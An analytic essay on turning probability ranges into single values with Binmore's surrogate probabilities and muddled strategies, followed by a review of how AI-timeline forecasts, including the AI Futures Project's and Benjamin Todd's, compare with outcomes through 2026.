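A forecaster who gives a probability of 52% to 72% that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2035 may still have to name a single price for a ticket on it. In *Rational Decisions* (2008), Binmore, who thinks Savage's theory applies only in small worlds, proposed a rule for turning such ranges into single numbers. He also showed there how players of a game could use ranges against each other. He revised the rule in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (online 2015, in print 2016).

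### Bounds from events that have probabilities

The paper's main example is a blind anthropologist from Mars at a roulette table. She hears the croupier call "low" for the numbers 1 to 18 and "high" for 19 to 36, and eventually she gives each a probability of one half. Then a new player starts betting on odd and even, a distinction she had ignored. She can now describe four events, such as "odd and low", but has probabilities only for low and high.

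Binmore calls the events that have probabilities measured. He bounds any other event E with them:

lower(E) = the largest P(M) of any measured event M that lies wholly inside E

upper(E) = the smallest P(M) of any measured event M that contains all of E.

Mathematicians call these the inner and outer measure of E. The only measured event inside "odd and low" is the impossible event, so the lower bound of "odd and low" is 0. Its upper bound is one half because "low" contains it.

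The invented forecaster's range can arise in the same way. Suppose she has measured her catch-all at 20% and arrival through her listed developments at 52%, 16% and 12% for the three periods, having now moved one point from the last row to the middle one. She has no probability for any date if something unlisted decides it. The largest measured event inside "arrival by the end of 2035" is arrival by then through a listed development, at 52%. The smallest measured event that contains it also includes the whole catch-all, for a total of 72%.

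A set of probability functions would give her the same range. But Binmore allows that giving an unmeasured event a probability may be meaningless, rather than assuming it has one she has failed to find.

### The weight on each bound

The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel Prize, put forward a way to combine two bounds in 1951, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The Hurwicz criterion is the weighted average

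π(E) = (1 − α) × lower(E) + α × upper(E),

where α is between 0 and 1. A pessimist with α = 0 values a bet on arrival by 2035 at 52%, and an optimist with α = 1 values it at 72%. With α = 0.25 the value is 57%.

Binmore calls π(E) a surrogate probability and defines it as the utility of a gamble that yields the best possible outcome if E happens and the worst otherwise, on a scale where those outcomes are worth 1 and 0. He assumes that π(E) depends only on the two bounds, since they contain all the relevant information the person has. He also assumes that a bet that pays only if both E happens and an independent coin lands heads is worth the chance of heads times the value of a bet on E alone. If these assumptions hold and π(E) changes smoothly with the bounds, π(E) must be a weighted average of them.

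His argument for equal weights also uses coins. In a simplified version with one fair coin, the forecaster wins a bet if transformative AI arrives by 2035 and the coin lands heads, or if it doesn't arrive by then and the coin lands tails. Whatever happens with AI, the coin gives her an even chance, so the bet should be worth 50%. Its lower bound is ½ × 52% + ½ × 28%, or 40%, and its upper bound is ½ × 72% + ½ × 48%, or 60%. The Hurwicz criterion therefore values it at 40% + α × 20%, which is 50% only if α is one half.

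A pessimist could reply that the order of events matters. If the coin is tossed first, she will hold either a bet on arrival, worth 52% to her, or a bet against it, worth 28%, and these average 40%. If the AI question is settled first, she will hold an even chance of winning. To remain a pessimist, she has to value the same bet differently depending on which is settled first. Binmore rules this out by assuming that the procedure for carrying out a gamble is irrelevant. That seems reasonable here, because neither order lets her act on what she learns.

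But in his 2017 paper on the foundations of decision theory, Binmore called the geometric mean of the bounds more attractive than the arithmetic mean, because it builds in some dislike of unknown odds and still allows the bounds to be updated by Bayes' rule. The unweighted geometric mean values the coin bet at √(0.40 × 0.60), or 49%, so it fails his earlier test. It also gives about 61% to arrival by 2035 and 37% to non-arrival, which add up to 98%. And it gives zero to any event with a lower bound of zero, however high the upper bound.

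### The book and the later paper

Binmore's book did not fix the values of the weights. 井神 (2012), in *Ken Binmore, "Rational Decisions"*, a review in Japanese, reports that Binmore used them to explain why people avoid unknown odds. The later paper argues that a rational person is not free to choose the weights.

The two versions also differ on gambles with more than two prizes. Suppose a research project has a utility of 0.8 if transformative AI arrives by 2035, 0.8 if it arrives between 2036 and 2050, and 0.2 otherwise, and that the forecaster has not measured the probability of any of these three outcomes. In the book, Binmore calculates the expected utility under every probability distribution that her information allows, then takes a weighted average of the lowest and the highest. With equal weights, the project is worth (0.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2, or 0.5. It would still be worth 0.5 if its utility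 for an arrival between 2036 and 2050 fell to 0.2.

The paper replaces this with what Binmore calls expectant utility. Each utility can be read as the chance of winning the best outcome in a lottery. An extreme pessimist values the project at the chance of winning all three lotteries, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. An extreme optimist values it at the chance of winning at least one, 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.968. The average of the two is about 0.55. The middle period now affects this average, which falls to about 0.45 if that period's utility drops to 0.2.

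The drawback is that the value depends on how she divides the future. If she merges the first two periods, in which the project is worth the same, its value falls from 0.55 to 0.50. Binmore accepts this sensitivity, which psychologists treat as an error in judgment. He argues that after a surprise people are also a little unsure what each prize will be like, so two periods with the same stated prize may not be interchangeable. In *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, Drechsler (2012) also considers uncertainty about options, and derives people's tendency to stay with the status quo from their dislike of it, assuming that the status quo has none.

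### Midpoints that add up to 110%

With equal weights, the value of a bet on each row of the forecaster's table is the midpoint of its range.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Lower bound (illustrative) | Upper bound (illustrative) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2035 | 52% | 72% | 62% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 16% | 36% | 26% |
| Later or never | 12% | 32% | 22% |
| Total | 80% | 140% | 110% |

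Every midpoint includes half of the catch-all, or 10 points, so the midpoints of three rows include 30 points from a catch-all of only 20. With ten rows, the midpoints would add up to 180%. In Binmore's roulette example, each of the 36 numbers has bounds of 0 and one half, so each midpoint is one quarter and together they add up to 9.

The midpoints for an event and its negation always add up to 100%, because each gets half of whatever is unmeasured. "No arrival by the end of 2035" has bounds of 28% and 48%, so its midpoint is 38%, which makes 100% when added to the 62% for arrival by then. Checking only such pairs would therefore turn up nothing wrong.

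Each midpoint is what one bet is worth to her on its own. The midpoints total 110%, so they aren't coherent credences, and Binmore doesn't claim they are. He uses "credence" for a logical degree of belief, which he says his theory doesn't cover.

If she used the midpoints as separate ticket prices, she would be open to a Dutch book. She can avoid this by valuing the tickets she would hold as a bundle. A ticket on the first row is worth $0.62. Tickets on the first two rows are together a bet on arrival by 2050, which has bounds of 68% and 88%. The pair is therefore worth $0.78, so the second ticket adds only $0.16. The third adds $0.22, which brings the total to $1.

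The same arithmetic makes her forecast depend on how the question is asked. If a survey asks directly about arrival between 2036 and 2050, her midpoint is 26%. If it asks about arrival by 2035 and by 2050, her midpoints are 62% and 78%, which leaves 16% for the years between. Readers who treat the 26% as a probability will get wrong totals when they add it to other figures, so she should publish the bounds.

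### From mixed strategies to muddled ones

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan to choose at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose a regulator can inspect only one of three companies each day. Cheating is worth 2 to a company that isn't inspected and −3 to one that is, and honesty is worth 0. If the regulator chooses by rolling a die, each company has a one in three chance of being inspected. Cheating is then worth ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 3 = ⅓ on average, which is more than honesty is worth, so all three companies cheat.

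Binmore replaces the die with a muddling box, a device whose outcomes have only lower and upper probabilities. A muddled strategy is a plan to act on whatever the box produces. Over many rolls of a die, each face comes up about a sixth of the time, but the relative frequencies of a muddling box's outcomes don't settle down in this way. *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (2023) offers a theory of random phenomena with such unstable frequencies.

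Suppose the regulator uses a box that gives each company bounds of 0% and 100%. With equal weights, each company values its chance of inspection at one half, and cheating is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 3, or −½. All three stay honest, although the regulator still inspects only one a day. The three chances add up to 150%, which is more than 100%, like the forecaster's 110%. Here the excess helps the regulator, but only if the companies follow Binmore's rule. A Bayesian company that saw no difference between itself and the other two would put its chance of inspection at one third and cheat.

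*How to make ambiguous strategies* (Pintér 2022) shows what a player can gain against pessimists. In a game devised by Joseph Greenberg, players A and B choose between peace and war. If both choose peace, all three players get 4. If war breaks out, player C can't tell who started it and can punish only A or B. With ordinary mixed strategies, the game has one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A chooses war half the time, B always chooses war, and C punishes each with equal probability. War is then certain, and the average payoffs are 4.5 for A, 4.5 for B and 0.5 for C.

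C can do better by using a box with bounds of 0% and 100% for punishing each player. If A and B judge every option by its worst case, war is worth 0 to each of them, so they choose peace and C's payoff rises from 0.5 to 4.

The threat fails against players who weight the bounds equally. War is worth 4.5 to A when C punishes at random and 0 when C punishes A, so it must be worth 9 when C punishes B. The midpoint of 0 and 9 is 4.5, more than the 4 A gets from peace. A will keep the peace only if it gives the upper bound a weight below 4/9. Binmore's argument for equal weights therefore removes one of the best reasons for muddling, at least where the box chooses between two targets.

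### A muddled equilibrium

In a muddled equilibrium, no player can gain by switching alone to another strategy, whether pure, mixed or muddled. 井神 reports that the book finds uncountably many such equilibria in the Battle of the Sexes, a standard game about a couple who want to go out together but prefer different outings. For illustration, suppose that if both go to a concert, Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If both go to a film, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If they go to different places, both get 0.

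In the ordinary mixed equilibrium, each player chooses their own favourite with probability ⅔. Bob then goes to the concert with probability ⅓, so Alice's expected payoff is 2 × ⅓ = ⅔ from the concert and 1 × ⅔ = ⅔ from the film. Since these are equal, she has no reason to change.

Now suppose Bob uses a muddling box that puts his chance of choosing the concert between ⅙ and ½, and so his chance of choosing the film between ½ and ⅚. The midpoints are still ⅓ and ⅔. With equal weights, both options are still worth ⅔ to Alice, and under the book's rule no mixed or muddled reply is worth more. The same holds for any range centred on ⅓, and Alice can muddle in the same way around ⅔. Each pair of widths for the two ranges gives a different equilibrium. In this version all of them are worth ⅔ to each player, so muddling adds equilibria without raising either player's payoff.

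### Building the box

Pintér notes that Binmore took muddling boxes as given, and describes how to build one. The player first chooses the bounds. A procedure that Stecher, Shields and Dickhaut published in 2011 then supplies a number between those bounds, and the player uses that number as the probability when choosing an action at random.

The procedure starts with a draw from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that it has no average. Each later draw comes from a Cauchy curve centred on the previous number, and from the third draw on, the curve's width depends on the number two draws back. The results vary so widely that their sample frequencies never settle, and an observer can't learn any probabilities from them.

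Pintér's conclusion that nobody can assign objective probabilities to the box's results seems too strong for an opponent who knows the recipe. Every step uses a stated distribution, and since the recipe treats positive and negative numbers alike, each draw is positive with probability exactly one half. The conclusion does hold for an opponent who has only the record of the box's results.

### Choices between known and unknown odds

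Experiments can test whether people weight the bounds equally. In a version of a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third. The bounds for white are 0 and two thirds, so with equal weights a bet on white is also worth one third. Many experiments have found that people prefer to bet on red, a preference called ambiguity aversion. The Hurwicz criterion explains it with a weight of less than one half on the upper bound.

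Binmore, Lisa Stewart and Alex Voorhoeve measured it in 2012 by looking for bets with known and unknown odds between which people were indifferent. Such a point reveals the weights. If a share r of the balls is red, a bet on white is worth α × (1 − r), so someone who is indifferent between red and white has

α = r ÷ (1 − r).

A person who is indifferent when a third of the balls are red has an implied weight of one half, while one who is indifferent when only a fifth are red has an implied weight of one quarter and so strongly dislikes unknown odds. According to Binmore, the experiment found very little ambiguity aversion. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) and Stahl (2014) had similar results.

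Binmore thinks the crucial step was to make it hard for participants to suspect the experimenter of manipulating the draw. He cites a 2009 study by Briony Pulford in which asking people whether they trusted the experimenter made them more averse to ambiguity. He doesn't count the low ambiguity aversion as a victory for expected utility theory, which seems to predict choices reasonably well only after researchers screen out participants who fail some other test of rationality.

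The result fits equal weights, but it fits just as well with the older idea of treating black and white as equally likely, which also gives white one third. An urn with three unknown colours would separate the two explanations. Suppose it holds 10 red balls and 30 that are black, white or green in unknown proportion. Treating the three colours as equally likely gives white 25%, the same as red. Binmore's rule takes the midpoint of white's bounds, 0% and 75%, which gives 37.5% and implies a clear preference for white over red, and likewise for black and green over red. This looks more like a preference for unknown odds than indifference to them, and it gets stronger as the number of unknown colours grows.

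### Surprises before and after they happen

Binmore designed the paper's theory for a person who has just been surprised after her small world had served her well. She has asked new questions and can describe new events, but she hasn't yet learned enough to give them probabilities. The theory deals with these events, and Binmore calls the result "expectant" utility because he sees it as a temporary expedient. The Martian can use the theory for odd and even once she has noticed them, but not for the 36 separate numbers, because she doesn't know that they exist.

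The forecaster can describe the catch-all today as "something not on the list", but to get round this problem she must also give it a probability. Her bounds of 52% and 72% depend on having measured it at 20%. If she declines to give it a number, she can't measure her listed developments either, because their total is 100% minus the catch-all's probability. Only the certain event and the impossible one then have probabilities, so every row of her table has bounds of 0% and 100% and a midpoint of 50%. Binmore's rule can replace her estimate of the chance of arrival by 2035 if something unlisted decides the date, but she still has to estimate how likely it is that something unlisted will decide it.

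Suppose a colleague then mentions a treaty to halt the training of larger models. If the treaty belongs in her catch-all, the bounds on its probability are 0% and 20%, and the midpoint is 10%. A war over chip factories would also get 10%, as would every other possibility later discovered within the same 20%.

The result is stranger if she had no catch-all. Her old events covered everything she considered possible, so the treaty must cut across them. The only measured event inside it is the impossible one, and the only one that contains it is the whole state space. She would therefore value a bet on the treaty at 50% just because she had heard of it. Her forecast of arrival by 2035 would stay at 65%, because that was already a measured event. A forecaster who has just discovered a major obstacle has more reason to start her reasoning over, as Binmore allows, than to keep these numbers.

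The bounds are also hard to revise as evidence comes in. 井神 complains that the book does little more than raise the question of how lower and upper probabilities before new information relate to those after it.

### A forecaster facing nature

Muddling helps when an opponent tries to predict a choice and reacts to the prediction. The supply of chips and the difficulty of research don't react to whether a foundation chose its grants with a muddling box. Under the book's rule, a foundation in this position can always do at least as well with a weighted coin, by fixing its probability at the box setting that gives the highest best case. This keeps the best case and can't make the worst case worse.

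The midpoint is more useful than the box in a decision against nature. If the forecaster must take or leave one bet that pays only if transformative AI arrives by 2035, she can use 62% to decide, and she would consistently value the opposite bet at 38%. The midpoint is most useful right after a surprise, before she has learned enough to assign probabilities inside the catch-all. For a plan whose results differ across three or more periods, the answer would depend on how she had divided the years.

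A forecaster may also have to forecast the behaviour of people who use muddled strategies. A government that wants to keep AI companies guessing might order inspections or training bans with no stable frequency. Years of studying its past decisions could then give her only a lower and an upper probability.

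## Comparing forecasts with what happened

A coherent forecast can still be inaccurate, and nobody can score the invented forecaster's 60%, 22% and 18% yet. But enough shorter-range predictions about AI can now be checked to show a pattern.

### Benchmarks, revenue and mathematics

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters predicted how well AI would do on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores AI had reached by June 2025, while the superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

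A single such result is weak evidence against the superforecasters, since an event with a probability of 7.2% should happen about one time in fourteen. Three together look much worse, but how much worse depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a probability of about 0.13% for all three. If faster general progress raised all three scores, the implied probability could be as high as 7.2%. The comparison between the groups also depends on independence. On each benchmark, the experts gave the outcome between 2.2 and 3.5 times the superforecasters' probability. Multiplying the three ratios favours the experts by about 17 to 1, but this may count the same evidence three times.

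More recent forecasts also predicted slower progress than occurred. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including some of his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
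| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people need for it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

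Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low, and the error was larger in mathematics. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would do this was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one such problem.

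Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd's own median for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the benchmarks are misleading. Data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it completing much shorter tasks at work than the benchmark trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of these tasks also grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends.

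Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but so far they have been about right on how little it would change the economy. The difference matters because transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. A forecaster who raises her 60% because of FrontierMath is assuming that economic change will follow progress on tests.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a blog post predicting how AI would develop over the next five years. *Introducing AI 2027* credits Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, with getting most things right. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also wrongly predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda.

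Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published a scenario called "AI 2027" in April 2025. In the scenario, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI surpasses human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but his median was 2028, and his colleagues' medians were later. The most likely year can come before the median because the many later years, each less likely, together hold a lot of the probability.

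The project has since given dates for several milestones. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's best human researchers, is a harder milestone. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median dates for the first two were:

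| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's date in August is later than his date in April only because the milestone is harder.

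Journalists reported the late-2025 forecasts as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a story in The Guardian, gave the project's new date for superintelligence as 2034. Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, thought many other people had moved their dates later because they had noticed how uneven AI's abilities were and how much inertia the real world has.

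Within months, the project reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to continued fast growth in METR's measurements of task length. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of task AI could handle was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5, both down from 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from completing tasks that take a person three years to completing tasks that take one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of estimating the date, one from how much AI speeds up programmers and one from AI companies' revenue. The forecasts in that update moved only slightly earlier.

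The largest change came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI's help with the research. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's help alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the earlier dates but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

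### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

A forecaster who keeps moving in the same direction seems to fail the test that Steele and Stefánsson set for the catch-all, under which her credence today should equal the average of those she might have later. For someone who revises by Bayes' rule, the test follows from the rules of probability. For any evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E).

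The invented forecaster may still know which way she will probably move. Suppose she sees an 80% chance that next year's models keep up with the trend, which would raise her forecast from 60% to 65%, and a 20% chance that they fall short, which would reduce it to 40%. The average is still 60% (0.80 × 65% + 0.20 × 40%), because the less likely fall would be four times as large as the rise. The same rule limits large changes. A forecaster at 10% can have at most a one in five chance of reaching 50%, because that outcome alone would contribute 10% to the average.

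This rule doesn't apply to median dates. Suppose half of her 60% falls before the end of 2030, and she spreads the probability evenly within each period. Her median is then in 2034. If she reaches the end of 2030 without transformative AI or any other relevant news, her credence in arrival by 2035 drops to 30 ÷ 70, or 43%, and her median moves to 2039. She can already give this later median a 70% chance without making a mistake, because there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then.

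The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so they show no steady drift. The errors Todd found are more worrying because most are in the same direction. People who read the same evidence can all make the same error through bad luck, but once they have seen the pattern they ought to allow for it. Suppose the invented forecaster reads Todd and decides there is a 50% chance that forecasts like hers still underestimate the speed of progress. If they do, she thinks the right figure for 2035 is 70%, and if they don't, 60%. She should move to 65% at once, unless her 60% already allowed for the past errors. After that, she has no reason to expect the next surprise to raise her estimate rather than lower it.

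Mowshowitz thinks much of the movement in November was overdue in this way, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* goes further and says that a major update on METR's report shows an earlier mistake. This is too strong as a general rule, because a forecaster with good probabilities will sometimes see an event she had given a 4% chance, and should then change her mind a lot. The complaint is more convincing in this case, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document accompanying one of its models, six weeks before the report came out. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anyone who trusted Anthropic's figure already knew most of what was new in the report.

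### New evidence and new possibilities

One can tell ordinary learning from awareness growth in this record by checking whether the forecaster had assigned the news a probability before it came. The AI Futures Project had done so for the speed-up that METR reported. Its August model simulates many possible courses of AI progress, and the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026 was less than 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive.

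Lifland and colleagues first dealt with the surprise by keeping the model and discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. With 1,000 simulations of equal weight, fewer than 40 would remain. This method applies Bayes' rule to a list of simulations, and it moved the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher to February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the dates later, because it implied slower growth between May and November. The calculation is sound if the model is, but it relies entirely on a few extreme simulations, which a modeller usually has the least reason to trust.

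They then considered whether different parameter values or a different structure could explain why the model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusions. Changing a parameter usually gives more weight to a course of events that the model already included, while changing the structure may add courses that no parameter values could produce. Adding such a course is not necessarily awareness growth, since the modeller may have already thought of it and left it out to keep the model simple.

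The project's other revisions look mostly like ordinary learning. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the new measurements to update quantities they were already estimating. In August they adopted new methods, which is closer to noticing a new consideration, but their dates barely changed.

The forecasters had also allowed for what they might be missing. In August Lifland made his own dates later than the model's to account for limitations and mistakes he couldn't identify. This had helped with an earlier model, whose dates were too early. In November the progress predicted by the newer model turned out to be too slow, even without his adjustment. Lifland had correctly suspected an error but guessed its direction wrong. The invented forecaster takes the same risk when she gives her catch-all a 40% chance of arrival by 2035, well below the 65% that her listed developments imply.

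### Missing possibilities or wrong weights

Forecasters could have underestimated AI because their lists left out the developments that sped it up, or because they gave those developments too little weight. The two errors can produce the same forecast, so nobody can tell from the forecast alone which one a person made. Suppose that in 2022 one person thinks a high benchmark score has a 5% chance if progress is slow and a 60% chance if it is fast. With weights of 95% on slow progress and 5% on fast, this person's forecast is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60%, or just under 8%. Another person has never thought of fast progress, but allows for errors in the slow trend and also arrives at about 8%.

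The reasons Todd gives for his errors suggest that he gave the wrong weights to possibilities he had considered, rather than leaving possibilities out. In early 2025 he knew that progress had been faster since 2024 but couldn't tell whether this would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. He also gave too little weight to further acceleration. In mathematics, he gave too much weight to the possibility that AI might do well on problems with known answers but still lack new ideas. He also misread the trend. On the kind of curve that benchmarks had been following, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a step from 10% to 12%. Todd says that he had corrected his mistakes about the trend and the curve by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. If his main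 problem had been missing possibilities, he would have had more trouble correcting it by looking at the results.

A well-known forecast from 2020 supports the same conclusion. Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation AGI would need, and then estimated when developers could afford it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the premises critics attacked have held up, but that the forecast date, centred on the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. This might count as a possibility missing from Cotra's forecast, but AI had hardly begun to speed up research in the first years after 2020, so it can't explain why progress was already faster than Cotra had calculated.

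However, the evidence is biased towards this answer. People can explain in detail how they misjudged a development they considered, but one they never considered may later seem so obvious that they believe they had thought of it. *AI #197* warns in December 2026 that AI will gain abilities in ways people aren't considering in advance, some of which will seem obvious in hindsight. Nobody asked the tournament's participants to list the ways AI might improve, so there is no record of which ones they hadn't considered.

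Wrong weights still explain the errors we can check better than missing possibilities do. Todd and the AI Futures Project wrote down the possibilities they were considering, and each time these included faster progress. This is encouraging for forecasts a year or two ahead, because forecasters can correct a weight when results come in. It is much less encouraging for forecasts about 2035, because there is more time for developments that nobody has listed.

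### The poker player who doesn't know the rules

The blogger Violet Hour argues in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* that a list of possibilities can be too poor to be worth assigning probabilities to. It makes sense for an experienced poker player to calculate the probability that an opponent holds a certain hand. Someone who doesn't know the rules, what a deck contains, or even what a card game is could also assign credences, based on a confused picture of the situation, and choose whatever had the highest expected value. But it would be more sensible for them to ask how the game works. Unlike an ideal reasoner, who has the complete list from the start, people must divide their time between improving the list and assigning probabilities to what is on it.

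Good forecasters of near events might seem to have shown that their numbers deserve trust. Violet Hour would extend that trust to distant events such as the arrival of AGI under three conditions:

- The forecasters are well calibrated on near-term questions, so that, for example, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen.
- We understand which of their mental habits make them so, and why those habits track whatever drives near-term events.
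- We have reason to think that similar forces drive the distant events.

Violet Hour believes that rain will keep making pavements wet because we have both a long record of it and an explanation for it. Forecasts of wars come fairly close to this standard, since the things that led politicians into past wars are likely to recur, but Violet Hour thinks forecasts of AGI do not.

Violet Hour also draws on the collapse of FTX. The economist Tyler Cowen had remarked that hardly anyone at the Future Fund saw the danger to the fund itself, and doubted that such people could predict dangers to humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander parodied this argument with a story in which a gunman wounds a climatologist in his own neighbourhood, and people then distrust his climate models because he didn't foresee the shooting. Violet Hour answers that the climatologist has detailed models of one subject, while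 the fund's circle claimed to judge risks of every kind. Missing a risk to their own fund is some evidence that they were considering the wrong list of risks, though it doesn't show that any particular estimate was wrong.

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised the related objection that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, meaning a group of similar cases from which to estimate its probability. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of crashing because they have records of many similar drivers. Because forecasters of extinction have neither such records nor a well-tested theory to replace them, Narayanan and Kapoor regarded the published probabilities as personal judgments too unreliable to guide governments. They were writing about extinction, but the arrival of transformative AI has no obvious reference class either.

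In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky answers a similar demand, that people ignore such forecasts until hundreds or thousands of experts have built a mature field and reached a consensus. He agrees that the discussion is small and insular, but argues that transformative AI might arrive before the field matures, and that stating a claim openly is the best way to find out what is wrong with it. He adds that anyone who always waits for consensus will never be among the first to notice something important. Karnofsky also defends giving explicit numbers and acting on them, which he calls the Bayesian mindset. According to Violet Hour, he presents this as an experiment that may bring benefits, above all clearer disagreements, and doesn't claim that it is the correct way to decide. Violet Hour replies that numbers can hide a disagreement, because two people who say 10% and 50% may expect AI to develop in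 quite different ways.

The methods Karnofsky used gave very different results, which supports part of the objection. A survey of researchers put the probability of transformative AI at about 20% by 2036 and about 70% by 2100. Cotra's approach gave more than 10% and about 80%, and Davidson's estimate from the history of AI research gave 8% and about 20%. If the answer depends this much on the method, none of these figures deserves as much trust as an insurer's.

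Events since then support Karnofsky in one respect, because the published numbers let others see how wrong forecasters were and in which direction. The AI Futures Project knew that its model needed examining because the model had given METR's result a probability of less than 4%. A forecaster who had only said that acceleration was possible would have had nothing to correct. Violet Hour had asked for a concrete story of the future before any probabilities, and such a story has also proved useful. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace described in "AI 2027", and Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts he scored.

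None of Violet Hour's three conditions is clearly met, though. Superforecasters, whose skill was supposed to carry over to AI, did worst on it. AI company leaders and the AI Futures Project did better, but nobody has shown why. They expected fast progress, which is what happened, and anyone inclined to expect it would have scored well whether or not they understood its causes.

People now disagree most about the last condition. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which is no evidence that the resulting systems will soon match top experts in everything else. People who expect a long delay usually think other things will hold up progress, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and METR's report doesn't address that. The scored forecasts form a small reference class, but it consists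 of predictions about tests, sales and tools over one to three years. The invented forecaster can use it to correct what she expects of AI models in 2028, but she has no comparable record for the step from capable models to a world changed on the scale of the industrial revolution.

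## Making decisions with incomplete forecasts

Suppose a foundation can't wait until 2035 to find out whether the invented forecaster was right, and asks her this year to choose between two AI safety research programmes. Programme S pays for short projects on the systems companies are building now. Programme L trains doctoral students in a new field and does most of its good after 2035. She can also split the money equally between them. The table shows how much good each choice would do, in invented units, and its expected value at three probabilities of transformative AI arriving by the end of 2035.

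| Choice | AI arrives by the end of 2035 | It doesn't | Expected value at 52% | At 60% | At 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme S | 10 | 0 | 5.20 | 6.00 | 7.20 |
| Programme L | 4 | 12 | 7.84 | 7.20 | 6.24 |
| Half to each | 7 | 6 | 6.52 | 6.60 | 6.72 |

If p is the probability of arrival by 2035, the expected value of S is 10p and that of L is 4p + 12(1 − p). L is the better choice whenever p is below two thirds. She should therefore choose L at 60%, just as she would at 10% or 65%, so she doesn't need an exact credence. With 20% on the catch-all, her forecast reaches two thirds only if the chance of arrival by 2035, given an unlisted development, is at least 73%. She guessed 40%, and even if she distrusts that guess, she can be fairly sure that 73% is too high.

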